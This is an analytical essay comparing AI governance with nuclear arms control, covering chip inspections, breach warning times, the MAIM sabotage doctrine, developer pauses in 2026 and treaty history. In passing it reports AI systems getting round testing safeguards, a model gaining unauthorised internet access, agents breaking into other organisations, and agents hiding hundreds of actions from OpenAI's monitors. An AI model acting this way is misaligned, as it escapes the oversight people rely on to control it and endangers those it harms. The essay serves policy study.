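Many specialists reject the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, so routine inspections can expose secret work. They argue that AI is essentially software, which makes it difficult or impossible to contain, especially once developers publish their models. They would rather have regulators supervise the release of AI products as the US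 Food and Drug Administration supervises medicines, and have an international body gather evidence as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

The objection is sound against any plan to count model files, but much weaker against counting chips, which are physical, come from few factories and need electricity. Afina and Lewis themselves say that training can require heavy investment and enormous processing power. Their point about traces, however, does apply to chips. A cotton cloth can pick up traces of uranium that left the building years ago, but a chip used in a forbidden run looks the same afterwards as one that wasn't. Inspectors who arrive after the run will learn nothing from the hardware, so they need records that already exist. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, so a chip count that is adequate today will become less adequate over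 time.

Stewart (2023) raises a different objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. He argues that states built nuclear inspections because they agreed on the threat, and that they will not act together on AI until they agree on how it could cause a catastrophe. Counting chips doesn't solve this problem, since governments won't open their data centres to inspectors over a danger they don't believe in. Governments have moved somewhat closer to agreement since he wrote. In September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. By November thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed the call, according to The Future Society, whose first recommendation was that governments agree on rules that inspectors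 can verify. Endorsing an appeal is much easier than admitting inspectors, so this is only weak evidence against Stewart.

Counting chips has an advantage over a general treaty on AI risk, because governments can agree to the count for different reasons. One may fear a runaway AI, another may fear terrorists, and a third may only want to know what its rival is building. Countries also accepted nuclear safeguards for different reasons, and reactor suppliers did so partly because safeguards made exports respectable.

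Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, accepts that inspections are useful but asks what happens after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reported Iran to the UN Security Council, whose sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors at 12 hours' notice, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

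The same would be true of chips. An inspectorate could report that 5,000 were missing, and a great power could protect whoever had them. The report would still be useful, because a government deciding whether to respond needs to know whether the chips are missing. Without waiting for the Security Council, suppliers could also refuse to sell the offender more chips, though this would do little against a state with its own chip industry. Wasil expects compliance to rise and fall with the politics, but he doesn't conclude that an IAEA for AI would fail. He thinks an agreement should aim to gain time for research rather than to last for ever.

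### How much doubt a government will accept

No set of checks is complete, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is tolerable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

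The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained, and five of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have had a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven a 55 per cent chance. Seismology could not show whether 55 per cent was enough. Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. An AI agreement would require the same kind of judgement about whether inspectors should check 300 chips or 17,000.

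Inspections also give away secrets, which is why Moscow wanted fewer of them. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance and let a joint body check their chip records. Neither would have to stop training, and each would get warning of what the other was doing. But a record of power use that confirms a declared run may also reveal how long it lasted and roughly how large the next model will be.

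Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. If the parties blur the records to protect secrets, opponents at home use the remaining doubt to demand more access. If better AI tools let inspectors find violations in blurred records, the same tools let them extract more secrets, so the parties want to blur the records further. This is a reason to doubt Baker's method of taking the difficulties one at a time. Agreement may still be possible, because Daley's argument depends on how much a given record reveals, which the pilots with coded records are meant to reduce. Daley also warns that the bargain appeals only to a state that doesn't expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

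Much of the doubt about compliance with nuclear agreements came from technical details that negotiators had treated as settled. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test underground weapons above 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better, so explosions there looked larger than they were, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations for years. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

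A limit on AI training is open to the same kind of dispute. Two chips with equal ratings can do different amounts of useful work, and American and Chinese chips are rated at different levels of precision. Panda and McKeon, whose essay uses the 1988 experiments as an example, urge AI researchers to settle such definitions and do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They propose that experts hold an exchange on verification and that governments have technical advisers ready before talks begin. The advice fits the test ban's history, since the scientists who measured each other's explosions in 1988 could not have developed their instruments in the few months it took to arrange the visits. Panda and McKeon also warn governments against planning only for the worst case, because a government that assumes every gap conceals a violation will never accept any set of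 checks.

They still expect politics to remain the main obstacle, and experience with the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, supports this view. Its sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton. The treaty also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but nobody can order one because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

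## Acting on a breach: warning time, sabotage and enforcement

A report of missing plutonium helps only if governments can act before the plutonium is in a bomb. The IAEA therefore spaces its inspections according to how long a state would need to build one. After an AI breach, governments can have years to respond or no time, and in most cases nobody has decided who would respond.

### From diverted material to a weapon

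The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon. The estimates assume the state already has the necessary plants, has practised on substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time to move the material to the plant and assemble the weapon. The table compares these times with the agency's traditional goals for detecting a diversion.

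| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous material, the detection goals allow more time than conversion takes. If inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal every 30 days and someone removes the metal at a random moment, there is only a one-in-three chance that the next visit falls within ten days. A state that took it the day after a visit would have almost a month. Seals and cameras narrow the gap, and the agency can visit more often. Before June 2025 its inspectors were in Iranian facilities nearly every day, according to The Business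 Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Washington research group NPEC, notes that the conversion times could change significantly if the agency lowered its "significant quantities", the amounts of material it assumes a bomb needs.

### How much time an AI breach leaves

A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy the one-terabyte model file in the earlier examples in about 13 minutes. If the thief is as well prepared as the state in the IAEA's estimates, the rest of the conversion takes hours, because a government or company with a large cluster only has to load the file and start the model. A criminal group would need to rent or buy chips. One or two servers can run a few copies, but few thieves could get enough chips to run the model on a large scale without being noticed. Chip controls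 therefore add warning time for harms that need many copies, such as a self-improvement loop, but hardly any for harms that need only one, such as advice on making a pathogen.

A secret training run leaves more time, but how much depends on the limit it breaks. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips would need about seven hours to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations, 29 days to reach 10^26, and nine and a half months to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27. Monthly inspections would catch a run months before it reached Aguirre's ceiling, but would almost always miss one that broke MIRI's. Stricter caps therefore need more frequent checks, and MIRI's would require continuous monitoring of large sites.

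The times in the next table are rough estimates for a response that begins as soon as somebody detects the breach.

| Breach | Time before serious harm is possible | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre under construction | Months to years | Power supply and delivery of chips |
| Forbidden training run at a known site | Hours to months | The limit and the size of the cluster |
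| Weights stolen by a group without chips | Days or weeks | Renting or buying chips |
| Weights stolen by a state with large clusters | Hours | Loading the model |
| AI agents breaking out of a test | Hours to days | How fast staff respond |
| Weights published | None | Anyone can download them |

However, detection often comes only after the event, leaving no warning time, as happened when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations in 2026.

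Governments also have different options for using the warning time. They may be able to prevent a nuclear weapon by seizing diverted plutonium or bombing the plant that is processing it. Nobody can seize every copy of a stolen model, so a warning is mainly useful for defence, such as repairing software before the thief attacks it. Governments can realistically stop the harm at its source only while a data centre is being built or a model is being trained, and sabotage proposals concentrate on this period.

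### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a great power cannot safely let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain a lasting monopoly on power. A threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and since each side knows this, no state can expect to win by racing. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

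*Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as the existing situation, which needs no treaty to take effect. By contrast, it predicts that states would abandon a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause. It argues that a threat of force would make restraint believable.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with espionage against developers' staff and offices. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders might steal weights, degrade training runs or make chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical strikes on the site or its power plant. At the top are attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a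 state could protect its project by building it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would run to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

To keep the standoff stable, each side has to know how the other would escalate, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should place large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They have to keep large stocks of chips away from governments or groups that might ignore the threat of sabotage. They also need some way to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services, such as data centres that answer customers' questions, so that they leave those services alone.

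Covert sabotage fits awkwardly with these conditions, because a threat deters only people who know that someone has carried it out or would. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a developer may mistake sabotage for a bug. That protects the saboteur from retaliation, but a government that thinks its run failed by accident will fix the supposed bug and try again.

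### Why nuclear deterrence is easier to maintain

Nuclear deterrence rests on facts that both sides can see. Countries have demonstrated their weapons by testing them. Each side can count the other's missile silos by satellite, and treaties added inspections. However, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February without a successor. Missiles on submarines would survive a surprise attack, so a country that attacks first can expect retaliation.

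The threat of nuclear retaliation works even if the retaliation comes late, because a submarine commander can fire hours after the attack and do just as much damage. Sabotage, however, has to succeed before the rival's project does. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), governments therefore have to judge how far a rival's research has progressed, whereas nuclear deterrence only requires them to recognise an attack on their own territory.

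A successful act of sabotage may gain little time. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so crashing a run sets them back only hours or days unless the attacker also corrupts the copies. Destroying the data center sets them back much further, but the weights may exist elsewhere and the researchers still know their methods. If each attack delays a project by six months, holding it back for five years takes ten successful attacks, and the developer will repair the weakness exposed by each one. As algorithms improve, training will also need less hardware, so the sites will become smaller and eventually hard to find.

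There is little historical evidence that great powers attack each other's nuclear programmes. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. They decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, so a strike on a data centre in either country would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that those raids did not. That risk makes physical strikes a less credible response to a breach than spying or hacking, which governments already use against nuclear-armed rivals.

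### Whether a rival can see the threshold

An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute objects that governments would not know when to act. The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles over the following weeks, but some senior officials refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. Nothing comparable would reveal the first superintelligence, because neither side is likely to know exactly when a self-improvement loop has started, and people may recognise superintelligence only gradually. The essay cites US officials' surprise at the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and at DeepSeek's cheap models as evidence that governments misjudge their rivals' progress.

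Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to learn about AI projects by spying, and claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most AI companies. They also think the threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand inspections, similar to the flights that the Open Skies Treaty once let countries make over one another's territory to check for missile deployments. AI systems could inspect projects on site and report only whether a project broke the rules, which would protect trade secrets.

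These methods could tell a government what a rival's researchers know, but the researchers may not know where the threshold is. OpenAI realised only overnight, in August 2026, that Astra might be Critical, so a spy who read every message in the company would not have found out any sooner. Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research was still in dispute after METR's review.

A state could instead act on something visible, such as a new data centre above a certain size. That would give it a clear trigger, but it would also threaten sites that mostly serve ordinary customers. Inspections could distinguish ordinary use from a breach, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but only if they became far better than the pilots on single racks. A government that can't tell how close its rival is may also strike too early as easily as too late.

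The Modern War Institute essay also warns that corrupted data might undo the training that keeps an AI connected to nuclear command systems behaving as its operators wish. The covert sabotage in MAIM includes poisoning data and corrupting weights, so it could cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent. The essay suggests that nuclear powers may eventually declare some kinds of interference off limits.

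### North Korea and Iran

North Korea's case shows how little an IAEA report to the UN Security Council can achieve, even with plenty of warning. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported it to the Council in February. North Korea then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

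Governments had three years and nine months between North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, far longer than any conversion time in the IAEA's table. They had enough information to act, but China did not want its neighbour to collapse, North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and negotiations produced promises that both sides disputed. The UN Security Council adopted its first sanctions for a nuclear test five days after the explosion. North Korea is still developing missiles to carry its warheads.

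Other governments used force against Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September offered a way to resume cooperation, but Iran declared it void on 20 November. These dates come from the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

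European governments also restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 through the "snapback" procedure of the 2015 agreement, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities again came under attack. The heavy fighting wound down in April, but talks on Iran's nuclear activities never got going. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

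Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in November 2025 that the June strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to make a bomb, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. He added that a country with the knowledge can rebuild.

The bombing also left inspectors unable to monitor the programme. In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to locate this uranium, or a further 8,600 kilograms at lower enrichment, for more than a year. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains that inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing stopped the visit. It rightly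 cautions that failing to verify the uranium is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme and force Iran to negotiate it away have not succeeded so far.

The loss of inspections is the more troubling result for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to accept inspectors under threat of sabotage. The Business Times notes that military action twice followed findings by the IAEA, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. A state that registered its chips and let inspectors into its data centres would likewise be giving potential attackers a list of targets. Supporters of MAIM can fairly object that Iran is a poor test, because deterrence is meant to work before anyone attacks and because Iran could not threaten its attackers' programmes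 in return. But even a stable standoff would need inspectors to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, and inspections would be the first thing lost if a state misjudged the situation.

Israel and the United States could hit buildings whose locations they knew, but a few hundred kilograms of uranium went missing. Strikes on an AI project would also leave behind material that is hard to find, because a model's weights fit on a disk.

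### Companies that stopped themselves

No treaty or inspectorate has yet halted an AI project. An American export order of June 2026 briefly took two Anthropic models offline. Developers have imposed all other enforcement on themselves. The table lists the main halts of 2026.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August |
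| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards improve |

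OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August halt to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company also moved resources into safety work (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It called the second halt in September because a model had gained unauthorised internet access. A week later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

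These halts were quick, which is their main advantage over anything the Security Council has done. OpenAI stopped training within days of finding the problem, and no government or other company had to agree. But the halts were also short, and the companies decided when to end them. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but the public learned of the restart only three weeks after it happened.

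METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither group had verified the repairs. At a nuclear plant, the regulator would normally inspect safety repairs before the reactor restarted.

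Anthropic's November delay was different because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, or how well their behaviour matches human intentions. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

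A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since nobody outside had seen the original November start date or will see the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. Securities law is therefore, for now, a stronger check on the announcement than any AI rule. Evaluators inside the companies could provide a better check, but Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

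Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also announced a rule that deliberately creates warning time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, though Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

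Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly short. Even on his optimistic assumption that today's models are six generations away from a dangerous level, the waits would total only 84 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible.

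The rule would matter more if development sped up. A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month cycle by about 8 per cent, but it lengthens a one-month cycle by nearly half, and a 90-day wait would make the one-month cycle four times as long. However, a developer could avoid part of the delay by continuing its research with the previous model.

A waiting period also has to be long enough for testers to confirm what a model can do. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical. Under a 14-day rule, Astra could have been working on its successor for 11 days before that confirmation.

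## Getting rival states and companies to accept limits

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. To bind rivals, governments have to agree on a limit, and nuclear diplomacy offers two main examples of attempts to do so. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put the dangerous parts of the atomic industry under international ownership, but the Soviet Union never accepted it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, and nearly all of them have complied.

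### The offer of 1946

In early 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not keep states from building bombs. If every country ran its own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, inspectors would have to judge the intentions of thousands of people doing lawful work. The advisers proposed an international authority that would own and run these facilities. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be violating the agreement, whatever it planned to do with the ore. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so no government could gain much of a lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

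Bernard Baruch, a financier who led the American delegation, put a revised version to a United Nations commission on 14 June. He added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones first, then settle the controls.

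Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If Washington had then found a reason to delay disarming, Moscow would have lost its secrecy and its chance to catch up. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building some. According to *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The IAEA, created in 1957, had much weaker powers than the agency Baruch had proposed.

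A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes Gromyko's recollection, decades later, that Stalin would never have given up making his own bomb. American officials also thought they had time, which gave them little reason to make concessions. A 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one within months.

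*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for other technologies from the years 1944 to 1951. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, though some of that support may be shallow or cynical. Enthusiasm for an AI treaty among scientists and officials is therefore weak evidence that a government would sign one.

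Rival AI powers would have the same quarrel over who goes first, and disarmament would be harder to verify. American officials could have dismantled their few bombs in front of Soviet observers, who could have weighed the plutonium, but a company can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The country that leads in AI therefore can't prove that it has given up its lead. It can offer limits on future training, which inspectors may be able to check by monitoring the chips.

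### Why the 1968 bargain lasted

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised not to help others get one, and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and could expect help with it.

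The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required nothing difficult of the two superpowers. Neither wanted more nuclear states, and their promise to disarm had no deadline. Robichaud notes that the two still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. Most of the other members had no weapons programme to give up, and renouncing the bomb was worthwhile for them if their neighbours did the same.

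The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began weakly, with 46 members. France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. Robichaud describes how India's test in 1974 alarmed the countries that exported nuclear technology, which drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards. By 1975 the treaty had 91 members. After India's test the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb, and three states have done so since. Robichaud credits security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions with limiting the spread, but thinks the growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of them. He concludes that people who worry about AI should not despair if the first rules are weak, because they can grow stronger after warnings. Strengthening the nuclear rules took about three decades.

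An agreement between the United States and China to restrict their own AI development would require far more of the leading powers than the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it already had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

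The nearest thing to a counterexample is SALT, the first set of limits on long-range missiles, which the superpowers signed in 1972. It froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States kept 1,054 land-based missiles and by 1975 had fitted 550 of them with three warheads each, raising their total warheads from 1,054 to 2,154. Developers under a cap on compute would have the same reason to improve their algorithms. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, concedes that SALT did not reduce arsenals but credits it with preparing the way for later treaties that did.

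Agreement may be easier to reach on AI than on earlier weapons in one respect, because many researchers think a superintelligence might turn on its owner, which nobody expected of a bomb. Suppose two rival governments each value winning the race at 100, joint restraint at 50, losing at 0 and a loss of control that ruins everyone at −1,000. If one holds back, racing is the better choice for the other only while the chance of losing control is below about 4.5 per cent. Above that, each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If the rival races anyway, holding back removes little of the danger, while racing offers a chance of winning.

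The scores are invented, but they illustrate how the purpose of an agreement depends on how large governments believe the risk is. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent will cheat unless it fears being caught and punished, while one that puts it at 20 per cent mainly needs reassurance that its rival has stopped.

The nuclear treaties are themselves in poor condition. Since New START ended, no treaty has held the United States and Russia to its limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Chinese state newspaper also carried the view that three-way arms negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much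 smaller. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not agree on a document at their 2015 and 2022 review conferences. According to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), delegates to the 2026 conference failed to address the links between AI and nuclear weapons.

### Which of the old conditions AI meets

According to an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, radical proposals for controlling a technology are more realistic when the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people already feel a break in international affairs. The destruction of Hiroshima and the end of a world war met both conditions. The dangers of a future technology may not be so visible before governments try to control it.

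Great shocks do not reliably produce restraint. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, but it also led Stalin to order an all-out bomb programme within weeks. Narrower shocks did more for nuclear control, because each exposed a particular gap. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers set up a hotline, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to stricter inspections.

AI may be starting to cause shocks of that size. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China as technology outages grew in the United States. The outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Until the announcement, he had insisted that regulation would help China win.

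Agreement is easier when few states have the technology. Five states had tested a nuclear bomb by 1968, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models. The American and Chinese governments could settle much of the matter between them, but they are competing for other countries' support. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 members, and eight more have since joined, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Twenty-six countries have signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the supply chain for AI. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia and Singapore signed the latest American declaration and discussed cooperation on AI with Beijing days later.

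The superpowers also led rival blocs in the 1960s, but they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because each wanted to keep the bomb from its allies as well as its enemies. Washington and Beijing have no comparable shared interest in keeping AI from other countries. Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and Chinese diplomats present access to AI as a reason to join their organisation. The two governments do share a concern about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, which was behind their decision in May 2026 to hold formal talks, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

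The 1968 bargain also needed a benefit that the leading states could share without sharing the weapon. They could sell a country a power reactor and have inspectors monitor the fuel. Russia goes further at Iran's Bushehr plant, where it supplies the fuel and has agreed to take it back once it is spent. The closest AI counterpart is access to a model through its developer's servers, which the developer can monitor and cut off.

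Countries receiving that offer have reasons to distrust it. The June export order on Anthropic's models showed how suddenly access can end. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a September UN Security Council meeting at which Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, said closed American models had refused to help his team defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The team used an open Chinese model instead. At the same meeting, Pakistan's representative warned against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology".

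American policy is also moving away from the Atoms for Peace model of exporting the technology. In November 2026, according to KJZZ, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. To get others to accept limits on AI, the American government would have to reverse that policy or offer something else.

### Company heads as parties to the bargain

Nuclear diplomats could promise to control fissile material because their governments owned it. In the United States, a law passed in August 1946 made the federal government the sole owner. Companies own frontier AI, and Gibbons compares their heads with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She points out that an executive's decision to release a model could harm millions of people, though only later, through what users do with it.

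She thinks the nuclear comparison helps to the extent that it draws attention to how much responsibility one person holds. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having sole authority, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

The comparison exaggerates an executive's freedom in some respects. A president can order a launch within minutes, while a company prepares a release for weeks and its own reviewers can object. But voters choose a president, and nobody outside a company chooses its head. Internal checks can also fail, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

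Gibbons lists the Manhattan Project framing among the parts of the nuclear analogy that analysts have examined too little. The United States began the wartime project because it feared Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. Officials who see AI as a second Manhattan Project may likewise keep racing even after seeing evidence that their rival is further behind than they feared.

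On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and form a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it.

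A treaty is possible even when private companies own the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers private factories, and each member has to pass laws that let inspectors in. American chemical companies helped design the inspections. They also supported ratification, partly because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. AI companies might likewise accept inspectors if refusing meant losing foreign customers.

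This precedent supports LaRoche and Panda's argument that governing AI at home is the more urgent task. Washington can't credibly promise Beijing that American companies will respect a limit while no American law lets officials check. Roytburg notes that Altman weakened the usual objection, that domestic rules would hand the lead to China, when he told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and a law might impose longer ones.

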